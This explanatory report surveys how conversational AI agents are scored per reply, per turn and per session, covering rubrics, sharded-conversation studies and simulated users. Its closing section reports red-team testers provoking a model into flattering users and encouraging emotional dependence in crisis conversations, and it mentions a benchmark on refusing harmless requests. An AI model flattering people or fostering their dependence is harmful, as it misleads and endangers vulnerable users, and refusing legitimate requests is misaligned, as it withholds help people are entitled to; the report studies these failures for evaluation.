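# Scoring language-model dialogue agents by response, by turn and by session with expert rubrics

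## Units of scoring: a response, a turn, a session

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with a person. Most well-known agents now run on large language models, which produce text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. People ask these agents about symptoms and homework, and some turn to them in a crisis, so the quality of the conversation can matter a lot.

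Evaluators usually measure that quality by collecting conversations and having them graded by ordinary users, specialists such as physicians, or a second language model. A *turn* is one assistant reply together with the user message it answers, and a *session* is the whole conversation. A grader can score one reply, each reply separately, or the session as a whole, and an agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

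### Rubrics, criteria and holistic ratings

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria, often weighted, that a rater uses to grade a reply or a session. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. In its definition, a rubric for language models has explicit criteria and a structure that relates them, and it divides quality into independent units that different raters can check with the same result.

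A *criterion* is one line of a rubric, and ideally it describes a single behaviour that is either present or absent. "Asks which other medicines the user takes" is a much better criterion than "Gives sensible advice about medicines", which two careful doctors could read differently.

A *holistic rating* is a single overall grade for a reply or a session, perhaps 4 out of 5. Chen and colleagues regard it as a forerunner of the rubric. They place the analytic rubric, which has a separate scale for each of several qualities, between the holistic rating and the yes-or-no criterion, which they call atomic. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health agents that talk to patients, uses an analytic rubric. It scores each whole conversation on six five-point scales, and each scale lists failures that force a score of 1 however good the rest was. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026)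 uses atomic criteria. This benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring procedure) contains 718 conversations in which the user is in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. Clinicians revised or wrote 6,901 yes-or-no criteria for it, between 6 and 20 per conversation.

A developer can't tell from a holistic grade of 2 what went wrong, but can see it line by line in a rubric. However, a rubric omits whatever its writers forgot, and a reply can satisfy most of the lines and still not be adequate in an expert's view. Rein and colleagues concede that they have only weak evidence linking their score to clinicians' overall judgement. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing agents, uses both methods, scoring the session on 11 dimensions and adding an independent overall grade.

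### An example: a headache over four turns

The conversation below is invented. The rubric has four criteria for each reply, each worth a quarter of the turn's score: asking for any information still needed, giving safe advice, using what the user has said, and being clear.

| Turn | The user | The agent's reply | Criteria passed | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports a headache | Asks about the pain and gives cautious general advice | All four | 1.00 |
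| 2 | Describes a dull pain after a bad night | Recommends ibuprofen without asking about other medicines, and ignores the bad night | Clarity only | 0.25 |
| 3 | Mentions taking a blood thinner | Acknowledges the blood thinner but does not withdraw the ibuprofen advice | All except safety | 0.75 |
| 4 | Asks when to see a doctor | Answers the question well | All four | 1.00 |

Ibuprofen can cause bleeding, and the risk is higher for someone on a blood thinner. The agent should have told this user not to take it but never did. Suppose the rubric also has one criterion for the whole session, "withdraws the ibuprofen advice". The session fails that criterion, although the last reply scores full marks.

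### The four units

*Single-turn scoring* grades one reply to a prompt with no earlier conversation. In the example, only reply 1 fits, and it scores 1.00. *Final-turn scoring* grades only the last reply of a conversation, with the earlier turns as context. Reply 4, the last in the example, also scores 1.00.

*Turn-level scoring* grades each assistant reply separately. It gives scores of 1.00, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.00, from which a developer can see that reply 2 is the first to check. The scores do not show whether the agent ever corrected the mistake, and someone who saw only the scores might assume from the final 1.00 that it did.

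*Session-level scoring* grades the conversation as a whole, so it can include criteria that apply across replies, such as the withdrawal of earlier advice. The score can also be a holistic rating, which depends partly on the rater's memory. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological findings that people give extra weight to what comes first and last. In the headache session, the first and last replies are the two faultless ones.

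Research papers do not use these words consistently. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) criticises "turn-level" evaluation of role-playing agents, meaning grading one reply to a fixed history, which is called final-turn scoring above. Smith and colleagues call much the same procedure "single-turn" and use "per-turn" for rating every reply as a live conversation unfolds. It is safer to identify the unit of scoring from what the raters did than from the label.

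### Four choices behind every score

"Multi-turn evaluation" is looser still, because it doesn't specify what the rater sees, what the rater grades, who produced the earlier turns, or how the separate judgements are combined into one number. Older classifications separated some of these questions. *Spot The Bot* (2020) distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn methods, and "interactive" methods, in which the user judges the system, from "static" ones, in which outside experts do. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses "static" differently, to mean a test in which the model's reply has no influence on what the user says next. An outside expert can grade a live conversation, so a test can be static in the first sense and interactive in the second.

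*MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of difficult conversations, uses a language model as the judge and gives it only the final reply and a yes-or-no question specific to that case. The judge agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when it received the raw conversation and a general instruction to evaluate the reply. Because the question changed along with the amount of text, the result doesn't prove that hiding the conversation helps.

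Other designs show the rater more of the conversation than the agent saw. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), raters judging a reply could see the earlier context and the user's next message. That message is good evidence of whether the reply worked, but it also gives the rater hindsight. In the headache case, the message after reply 2 mentions the blood thinner, and a rater who has read it will probably judge reply 2 more harshly than one who has not.

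A rater can see a whole conversation but grade only a small part of it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reproduces the judge prompt for MT-Bench, an early benchmark of two-question conversations. The prompt directs the judge to concentrate on the answer to the second question and rate it from 1 to 10. Rein and colleagues also give their judges the full conversation and have them grade only the last reply. They argue that the user is left with that reply, so good advice abandoned in an earlier turn does not help. This is a fair reason not to credit early help that was later dropped, but it works less well for early harm that persists, as in the ibuprofen case, unless a criterion requires the last reply to repair it.

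**Who produced the earlier turns.** There are three common arrangements:

- Both sides of the history are fixed, and the model under test writes only the final reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, takes this route because a model that answers the first message in its own way can make the later recorded messages meaningless.
- The user's messages are fixed, and the model writes every reply. Rein and colleagues do this, after checking that the fixed messages still make sense when the replies around them change.
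- A live user answers whatever the model has just written. This may be a person or a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part so that researchers can produce conversations in bulk. MindEval, one of the two benchmarks in *CyclicJudge* (2026), consists of 50 mental-health scenarios, each a ten-turn session with a synthetic patient.

Using a fixed history changes what the score measures. If a new model receives the first three turns of the headache conversation as its history, that history contains ibuprofen advice the model might never have given. Its grade on reply 4 then measures how it handles another agent's error, but doesn't show whether it would have made the error itself.

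Rein and colleagues give each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 and report the share of the total weight that a reply earns. The best of their 25 models scored 88.4%, and the median model 71.4%. They also used the same verdicts to count the conversations in which a model satisfied every criterion. The best model did so in 40.4% of conversations, and the median was 2.3%. At session level, *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, takes a weighted sum of five aspects of the whole dialogue, with a weight of 0.30 for correctness and 0.10 for adaptability. A rule that turns many criterion or turn judgements into one session score is a *combination rule*. The four headache scores can produce a respectable session score or a failing one, depending on which rule the evaluator picks.

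### From telephone systems to language models

Much of the history of these methods concerns disagreement among raters. An *agreement coefficient* measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For categorical ratings, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend Cohen's kappa in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*.

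Researchers graded dialogue systems long before language models could hold a conversation. The 1997 framework PARADISE related users' overall satisfaction to task success and to drawbacks of the dialogue, such as its length. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021) credits PARADISE with making comparison possible across different systems and subjects. But PARADISE worked on whole dialogues and could not show an engineer where a call went wrong.

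Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, set out to find that moment. Three raters scored each of the 4,885 exchanges in 200 calls to a Pittsburgh telephone line for bus times, using a 1 to 5 measure named Interaction Quality. The raters, who stood in for experts, were advanced students of computer science and engineering. Every call began at 5, and the score normally moved by no more than a point per exchange. Under the guidelines, raters had to keep the history in mind, so a call that had gone badly for a long time needed some time to recover. Kappa was only 0.31, and in 21% of exchanges all three raters chose different scores. Their scores still rose and fell together (a rank correlation of 0.72), which suggests that they recognised the same deterioration but disagreed about what score to give it.

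Interaction Quality is therefore a turn-by-turn score that also reflects the session so far. Under those guidelines, the headache agent's excellent fourth reply would still score lower because of the second. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), who worked on the Alexa voice assistant at Amazon, thought this made faulty turns hard to pinpoint and demanded too much of raters. Their alternative, Response Quality, did not require raters to track the dialogue so far. Raters judged how well each response met the user's goal, again from 1 to 5, and could use the user's next reaction as evidence.

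In a trial with eight users, Response Quality raters' scores correlated at 0.94 with each other, and their average ratings correlated at 0.76 with the users' own. For Interaction Quality, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.36. However, six of the eight kinds of task in the trial were single-turn requests, which offer little for a running score like Interaction Quality to measure. Interaction Quality had done better in the setting it was designed for, where *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.66 with user satisfaction in the laboratory.

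Open-ended chatbots posed a different problem because small talk has no goal for a response to meet. According to *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), comparisons of two systems at the time typically took a history from a conversation between humans and varied a single utterance, while fuller tests had people rate a whole conversation on a short scale after it ended. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) used both units. Crowdworkers read 124 conversations, some with the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku and some between two humans, without knowing which was which. They rated three replies from each conversation and then the conversation as a whole.

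Meena scored higher than the humans on individual replies, with an average overall grade of 4.19 out of 5 against 3.85, but lower on whole conversations, with 4.11 against 4.60. Its weaknesses were lack of variety and shallow treatment of topics, which are hard to see in a single reply. Three replies per conversation is a small sample, and the systems are long obsolete, but the reversal still clearly shows that the choice of unit can change which system scores higher.

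Later datasets often collected both kinds of rating from the same person. The raters for *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) graded every turn and then answered questions about the dialogue. In the 2022 study of user satisfaction, raters could not return to their turn ratings once they had moved on to rating the whole dialogue. Human grades for whole conversations were still scarce. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) assembled six turn-level and six dialogue-level datasets. Every turn-level set already had human grades for overall quality, but only one dialogue-level set had human grades for the qualities under study, so the researchers used GPT-4 to supply the missing grades for the other five.

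Language models then took over much of the judging. Chen and colleagues describe the period up to 2023 as a shift from holistic judgements to explicit criteria, and by 2025 atomic rubrics were being used in medicine, in a test of health conversations called HealthBench. Most of this newer work still grades a single reply. Rubrics for whole sessions have multiplied in 2026, particularly for role-playing agents, where model rankings have again differed between replies and sessions. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall grade for complete sessions, but a different model led on individual replies.

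## What a single-response score misses, and when it is enough

Scores for single replies and whole sessions can rank models differently simply because the sessions contain harder tasks. To measure how much conversation itself lowers performance, an evaluator has to keep the task the same and change only how the model receives it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) later named one of its outstanding papers.

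### One task, given three ways

In one of their problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers split this problem into five short messages, which they call *shards*. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four add the sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

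| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem in one message |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a bulleted list in one message |
| SHARDED | One shard per message, with a reply from the model after each |

If a model answers as soon as it has the rate and the target, its answer will be three hours. That answer is reasonable until the user mentions the melting, and then the model has to retract it. CONCAT controls for the rewording. If splitting the problem had lost information, models would also do badly when given the pieces as a list.

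The study used 600 instructions from six kinds of task: writing Python code, querying a database, calling software tools, school maths, captioning tables and summarising documents. In the SHARDED condition, a simulated user revealed at most one shard per turn. An automatic scorer graded each answer the model gave, and the conversation stopped at the first correct one or when the shards ran out. This rule favours SHARDED, because a model may get several attempts there but only one in the other conditions.

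The study tested fifteen models, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. Scores of about 90% under FULL fell to about 65% under SHARDED, a relative loss of 28%. The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is the mean of the relative losses on each task, so a task with low scores, such as summarising, counts as much as one with high scores. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller trial with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to produce the effect.

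The best models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its percentages are out of date, but its design has dated less.

Laban and colleagues also split the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they took a model's ten runs and called the 90th-percentile score its *aptitude*, roughly what it can do on a good run. Its *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Suppose a model averages 60% on ten problems. It may solve six of them every time and the other four never, which makes it perfectly reliable but unable to solve four of the problems. Or it may solve nine of them on six or seven runs out of ten, which means it is able to solve almost all of the problems but solves none of them reliably.

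The models under SHARDED looked more like the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average while unreliability rose by 112%, and a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart, so one conversation per task is a poor sample. Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's wording, cut GPT-4o's unreliability under FULL from 17.8 to 2.8. It hardly helped under SHARDED, where unreliability was still about 30 with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user. A slightly different early reply leads to a different next message, and the conversations diverge.

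### Why the models got lost

The researchers found four habits behind the drop:

- **Answering too early.** On code and maths, conversations in which the model first offered an answer in the opening fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. Where it waited until the last fifth, they scored 64.4.
- **Clinging to earlier attempts.** Answers grew longer with each attempt, as the model patched its old solution instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written under FULL.
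- **Neglecting the middle.** In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn, against 8% for documents from turns 2 and 3.
- **Talking too much.** On five of the six tasks, scores were 10 to 50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest.

The timing figures pool different problems, so early answers may be linked to bad outcomes partly because they are more common on problems that tend to go badly anyway. The length comparison is more reliable because it compares runs of the same instruction by the same model.

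A further trial tested the conversation's effect more directly by having the simulated user restate every shard in one last message after an ordinary SHARDED conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no conversation before it. The last message contained everything the model needed, so something in the earlier turns was still lowering its score.

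### The 2026 repetitions

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in September 2026 with five models and 627 instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between FULL and SHARDED was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These gaps are smaller than in the first study, but some of the apparent improvement comes from the set-up. GPT-4o was in both studies, and with the six tasks weighted equally it lost about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second.

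Grok 4.5 had the highest score under FULL, but Luna had the smallest gap. Li and colleagues conclude that one-shot rankings do not predict robustness in conversation. Even so, a model that starts higher and loses a little more can still finish first. The 2025 results show a clearer change of order. On the tool-calling task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 under FULL and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0, but under SHARDED they scored 36.3 and 71.0. A developer who had chosen between them on single-turn scores would have picked the model that did much worse in conversation.

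A single-turn test can still pick the right method while overestimating how well it will work. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran the same design on systems that look up documents before answering, with ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations. The average loss was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages so far and 16.3% when it used only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47%. The best of the seven search methods lost the most points, but its lead was large enough that it still ranked first.

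### Turn Surgery: removing one reply at a time

A model's own earlier replies can either hurt or help its last one. Li and colleagues first replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but on tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. The effect was almost the same in the conversations where they repeated the filler word to match the length of the original replies, so the shorter history doesn't explain it.

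To tell them apart the researchers devised a procedure they call *Turn Surgery*:

1. Take a finished conversation in which the model failed under SHARDED after succeeding under FULL. On tasks with graded scores, a loss of at least 0.10 qualifies.
2. Replace one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and leave everything before it alone.
3. Replay the user's later messages exactly as recorded, and let the same model write new replies to them.
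4. Score the last reply and subtract the original score.
5. Return to the original conversation and repeat with the next reply.

The removal test covered 237 conversations, spread across the models and tasks and chosen before any results were known. In 151 of them (63.7%), there was at least one reply whose removal improved the ending. In 100 of those there was more than one, so a bad ending often couldn't be traced to a single reply. With conversations weighted equally, removing a reply made no difference in 57.6% of cases, improved the ending in 31.5% and worsened it in 10.8%. The effect of removing a reply depended little on its position. Its correlation with the reply's place in the conversation was −0.139, and its correlation with the reply's distance from the end was practically zero.

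The 63.7% figure probably overestimates how often one particular reply caused the failure. The researchers picked these conversations because they had failed, and tried about six removals on each. They compared each result with the original score, not with a rerun of the unchanged conversation. Models this erratic would do better on some reruns by chance, even with nothing removed. The researchers repeated 60 of the largest effects twice more, and 43 came out the same way every time. That consistency is decent, but chance could still explain many of the effects.

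A user's next message can also depend on the model's reply. If the snowball model said "three hours" at the fourth turn, a real user would quite likely object at once that the snowballs melt. If it said only "Acknowledged", the same user might ask what it was waiting for. Turn Surgery sends the recorded fifth message in both cases. Li and colleagues accept that their effects hold for the messages the user had already sent, and that a different reply might have led a real user to send different ones.

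### Good endings and good turns

All of these experiments grade the answer a conversation arrives at. A program runs the code or compares the number with the right one, and nobody rates individual replies, such as whether the second one asked a useful question. The experiments are strong evidence that developers should test conversational agents in conversation. They can't show whether each turn needs its own rubric, because none of them compares grades for individual replies with the outcome of the conversation.

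Turn Surgery singles out individual replies by experiment, after the fact, from their effect on the ending, whereas a rater with a rubric would have to spot them by reading. The two methods may disagree, because a sensible reply can lead a model into error later and a sloppy one may change nothing. More than half of the replies made no difference to the result, so a strict turn rubric could mark down many harmless ones. The missing experiment would have raters grade every reply first, and researchers would then check whether the low-graded replies are the ones whose removal helps.

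When an answer can be checked, scoring only the end of a conversation can tell an evaluator a lot. *Interactive reasoning* means deciding over several turns what to ask, what to conclude and what to revise as information arrives. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 46 situation puzzles, which are short, odd stories with a hidden explanation. The model had 20 moves, and could use each one to ask a yes-or-no question or propose a solution. Without questions, none of the six models solved any puzzles, partly because the researchers kept only puzzles that need questions. With questions, the best model solved 30.4% and the worst 4.3%. Even so, the conversations revealed clear differences between models that had all scored the same on the single-turn test.

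In a second task from the same paper, models had to reproduce a web page from a vague description. Twenty rounds of questions raised the most improved model's score only from 53.2 to 57.1 and the least improved model's from 48.9 to 49.0, so an evaluator could learn most of what there was to know from a single attempt.

*MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to 40 interactive tasks with 3,600 instances. In one task, some members of a group are impostors. The model names three members at a time, and a program replies whether most of them are impostors. Because the program also has the right answer, it can run and score the whole session without a human or language-model judge. It can also count wasted and illegal moves, which gives turn-level measures without an expert-written rubric.

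Conversations in medicine, mental-health support and tutoring rarely end in a result that a program can check, such as whether a frightened person was well looked after. A bad reply mid-conversation can also matter in itself, because the user with the headache may have taken the ibuprofen long before the agent gives an excellent last answer. This is a good reason to want criteria for individual turns, but the snowball and database experiments do not show that such criteria work. DistressBench also has a gap between its single-turn and multi-turn cases, but Rein and colleagues could not identify the cause.

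### The case for grading single responses

Sharding deliberately makes every message incomplete, but in real conversations people sometimes change the subject or ask something that stands on its own. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a language model sort the user messages in real chat logs and found that 36.4% of those in multi-turn conversations were self-contained. An evaluator could grade the replies to these messages without the rest of the conversation. Nearly two thirds of the messages depended on something earlier, and when the researchers deleted all the earlier conversation, the replies became clearly worse.

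Some longer tasks also divide into independent parts. Laban and colleagues tested two models on a seventh task, translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither got noticeably worse. A new sentence adds to the translation without changing what came before, whereas the last message in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

Single-turn scores can also rank models in nearly the right order even when conversation makes most of them worse. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) took self-contained requests from an existing single-turn test and placed related questions and answers before them. A language-model judge then compared each model's replies with and without these earlier turns. Nine of the ten models did worse with the earlier turns, winning between 34.0% and 48.5% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When the researchers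 scored all the models against a common reference, the order was nearly the same as in the single-turn test. Two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and in each pair the single-turn scores were less than two points apart.

This is the best evidence for the cheaper test, but an older model, GPT-4, wrote all the earlier replies. The evidence therefore comes from what this report calls final-turn scoring, and it doesn't show how a model's own mistakes affect its later replies, which is what Turn Surgery examines.

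Another argument is that the gap is temporary. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five small models in two stages to close it. The first stage taught a model to delay its answer or ask for missing information until it had everything. The second presented each problem both as a complete list and spread over a conversation, and trained the model to give each word of its final answer in the conversation a probability closer to the one it gave with the list. No stronger model supplied the answers. On maths, this closed 75 to 100% of the gap, and the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-turn performance. Instructing a model to wait closed far less of the gap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, address the same drop by rewarding models for correct answers and for abstaining.

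These results are limited to small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), a main test of about 100 problems and a cooperative simulated user. Even if the method worked everywhere, developers would still need conversation tests to see its effect. Before training, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.5 under FULL and 44.7 under SHARDED. Afterwards it scored 73.8 and 71.7. The single-response score rose by only 1.3 points, while the conversation score rose by 27.

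Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because of how users express themselves. People leave out details, and a model trained to be helpful assumes what an average user would want. The simulated users in these tests then don't correct the wrong guess. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on four tasks under FULL and 48.5% under SHARDED. Adding a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request raised the SHARDED score to 72.6%. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory tool that stored facts about the user barely helped.

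Liu and colleagues are surely right that a passive user makes matters worse. But by the last turn of a SHARDED conversation the model has all the information, which is why the rewriting works. This doesn't fit their stronger claim that larger models and better training cannot fix the problem because information is missing. Chen and colleagues also fixed most of the problem by training, at least on small models. Liu and colleagues also describe the relative loss in the 2025 data as a roughly constant 60%, but 60% is about the share of performance that the models kept.

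It is hard to say whether a more realistic user would raise or lower these figures. An attentive user would catch some wrong guesses, but Laban and colleagues think their figures are too low because their simulated user always supplies all the information eventually and never gives up or gets sidetracked. Whether the user or the model is at fault hardly matters when choosing a test, because the failure occurs in conversation and a single-turn score doesn't show it.

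Single-turn scoring is also much cheaper than scoring whole conversations. It needs no simulated user, every model gets an identical prompt, and the answers vary much less from run to run (2.8 against roughly 30 for GPT-4o). An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore cover far more tasks. If the agent's work consists of separate questions, those extra tasks are more useful than a few elaborate conversations.

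### Deciding which test to use

To decide whether single-response scoring is enough, an evaluator can start with a sample of the agent's real conversations, or the closest available substitute. A subject expert answers two questions about each user message: could a competent human reply well without seeing earlier messages or asking anything back, and could a later message make that reply wrong? If the answers are nearly always yes to the first and no to the second, single-response scoring is enough. Translation and fact lookup will often pass. "I have a headache" fails both tests, because a good reply asks about the pain, and the user may mention two messages later that they take a blood thinner.

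If a fair number of messages fail, it is worth running a small version of the snowball experiment on the agent's own tasks:

1. Write each task out in full, then cut it into the pieces a user would plausibly send.
2. Give every candidate system the full version, the list and the piecemeal version, with several runs of each.
3. Check that the list scores about as well as the full version. If it doesn't, the cutting has damaged the task.
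4. Compare the full and piecemeal versions twice, once for the size of the drop and once for the order of the systems.

Laban and colleagues needed only about three hours of manual work per 100 instructions, and they estimated that simulating their 200,000 conversations cost around $5,000. Tasks without a checkable answer take more work, because someone has to grade how each conversation ends.

A team that only wants to choose between two systems can accept a large drop as long as the ranking stays the same, and can keep using single responses for routine comparisons. A large drop does matter to a team that wants to know how well the agent will serve its users, because the single-turn score will be too high. Both teams should repeat the trial whenever the model changes, because the two versions of Llama looked so similar when judged on one reply. If a bad reply can hurt someone before the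 agent can correct it, the team should test whole conversations, however small the drop is.

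## Producing the conversations to be scored

Teams that grade whole conversations usually get them from five sources, which differ mainly in how freely the user can respond to the agent.

| Source | What it can reveal | Cost | How it biases the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed history, one new reply | Use of earlier information, repair of another agent's mistake | One reply per case | Hides mistakes the agent would have made earlier |
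| Fixed user messages, every reply regenerated | The effect of the agent's own replies on its later ones | A few replies per case, and a check that the messages still fit | Gives every agent the same information, whether or not it asked |
| Simulated user who reacts | Questioning, correcting, knowing when to stop | Cents per conversation, after the work of building and checking the simulator | Often too favourable, because the user is so cooperative |
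| Human actor | All of that, plus reactions nobody scripted | Minutes or hours of paid time per conversation | Varies with the actor, and no two agents get the same conversation |
| Logs of real use | What users actually want and do | Little to collect, but consent and anonymisation take work | Covers only agents already in use and the people who chose them |

The source of the conversations also limits which criteria make sense. In any of these conversations, an evaluator can check whether the agent asks about other medicines. The evaluator can see what the agent does with the answer only in the last three, because only there can the user respond to the question the agent actually asked.

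### When the user's messages are fixed

A fixed conversation history gives every agent the same test, but any mistakes in the earlier replies are someone else's. If only the user's messages are fixed, the agent writes all the replies itself and has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

As in Turn Surgery, the drawback is that the recorded messages may not fit the new replies. If a new agent opens the headache conversation by asking about other medicines instead of the pain, the scripted user still describes the pain and mentions the blood thinner only in the next message. The agent gains nothing from asking the better question, because the user mentions the blood thinner at the same point even if the agent never asks.

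Rein and colleagues checked how often this kind of mismatch happened in DistressBench, where clinicians had written the user's messages around one preview set of replies. The researchers took 18 of the 419 multi-turn tasks, had four models write all new replies, and checked whether each fixed message was still plausible after the new reply before it. The benchmark met their requirement that at least 90% of these transitions be acceptable.

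Nearly all the tasks have three user messages, and so two transitions, which means the check covered roughly 144 transitions and could have passed with about 14 bad ones. This is a sensible minimum, but it's small. It covered about 4% of the multi-turn tasks and used four models, compared with 25 in the final study. Rein and colleagues don't report the exact rate or who judged the transitions. A 90% threshold is also much safer for short scripts. If each transition independently has a 90% chance of making sense, 81% of three-message conversations will be coherent throughout, but only 39% of ten-message ones.

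Even a coherent script can't react to the model's replies. A person in crisis may become more desperate or leave after a cold reply, but the scripted user continues as planned. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts cannot test how a model adapts to a user who escalates, and they treat their result as a lower bound on the risk.

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) scripts only part of the user's side of each conversation. Its benchmark has 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student's question about how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. After the first request, the script fixes only the type of each user message, and a language model words the message to fit what the agent has just said. The seven types include explaining the purpose, pushing back and saying little more than "I see".

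This keeps the order of moves the same for every agent and removes most of the odd transitions. The user still isn't fully responsive, because the script can require a complaint right after a helpful reply.

### Simulated users that wait for the question

To test whether an agent asks good questions, the user has to know something and keep it back until the agent asks. The simulated user in the snowball experiments didn't do this, since it supplied every fact eventually. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, built a patient simulator that does. It has 5,200 invented patients, and the score depends on whether the model playing the doctor asks what a competent doctor would. An interview works like this:

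1. Software splits the patient's record into single facts, such as headaches, a duration of two weeks and bright light as a trigger.
2. A language model plays the patient and answers from those facts. If the doctor asks about something the record leaves out, the patient gives a plausible answer that doesn't contradict it.
3. The system compares each answer with the facts. If they conflict, it suppresses the answer and sends the patient model a correction, for example that the record describes a non-smoker.
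4. The correction stays in the patient model's context so that the error doesn't return.
5. The interview ends when the doctor model stops it or after 12 turns.

With ordinary instructions alone, the simulated patient invented facts at a rate of 0.129. Tying the patient to the record reduced the rate to 0.076, and adding the corrections reduced it to 0.049. Some inventions remained, so Gong and colleagues' description of the simulation as "hallucination-free" is too strong. If 0.049 is the rate per answer, about 45% of 12-turn interviews would still contain at least one invention, and a doctor model could lose marks for following it up.

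The interviews showed differences in pace that a fixed history would have hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions matched about 52% of the expected ones by the ninth or tenth turn. GPT-5 was below 30% at the fourth turn but was still improving in the longest interviews, so a tighter turn limit would have hurt it more than Gemini. Both models are now old, but any turn limit will favour agents that ask their best questions early. DeepSeek-V3 both played the patient and evaluated the questioning, which may also have biased the results.

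AskBench applies the same principle to ordinary exam questions. For half of the benchmark, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, took questions with known answers and removed details that affect the answer. In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The agent sees only "a patient" with chest pain, and a hidden checklist lists the missing details. In the other half, the question is complete but the user confidently states something false, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion. Each half has 400 questions, drawn equally from four existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning.

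A second language model runs the conversation. It decides whether each message from the agent is a question or a final answer. It grades a final answer against the hidden original. If the agent asks a question, the model replies as the user, under instructions to answer only what the agent asked. The agent normally has three turns and must give its final answer on the last.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86 to 95% of the complete questions correctly, depending on the subject. When details were missing, its accuracy was 56.7%, although it obtained every missing detail before answering in only 12.4% of cases. Evidently it guessed well or didn't need some of the details, and an audit of 50 questions found some where the missing information was not strictly decisive. Zhao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to ask for missing details before answering. It collected all the details in 67.9%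 of cases and answered 61.5% correctly.

The model that played the user and graded the answers had also supplied the rewards in that training, so part of the gain could have come from adapting to one simulated user. When Zhao and colleagues used a different judge, the trained model still did better. They also tried two other simulators on 50 conversations and got similar statistics. This suggests that the choice among these simulators matters little, but it doesn't show that any of the three resembles a person.

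### Human actors and real logs

People can improvise in ways a script or fact sheet doesn't allow. As a supplement to DistressBench, Rein and colleagues had trained testers try to provoke failures in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model. Eighteen conversations contained at least one violation. The model flattered or agreed with the user inappropriately in 15 and encouraged emotional dependence in 10. Problems like these can take far longer than three messages to develop. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the 18 out of 20 rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter violations.

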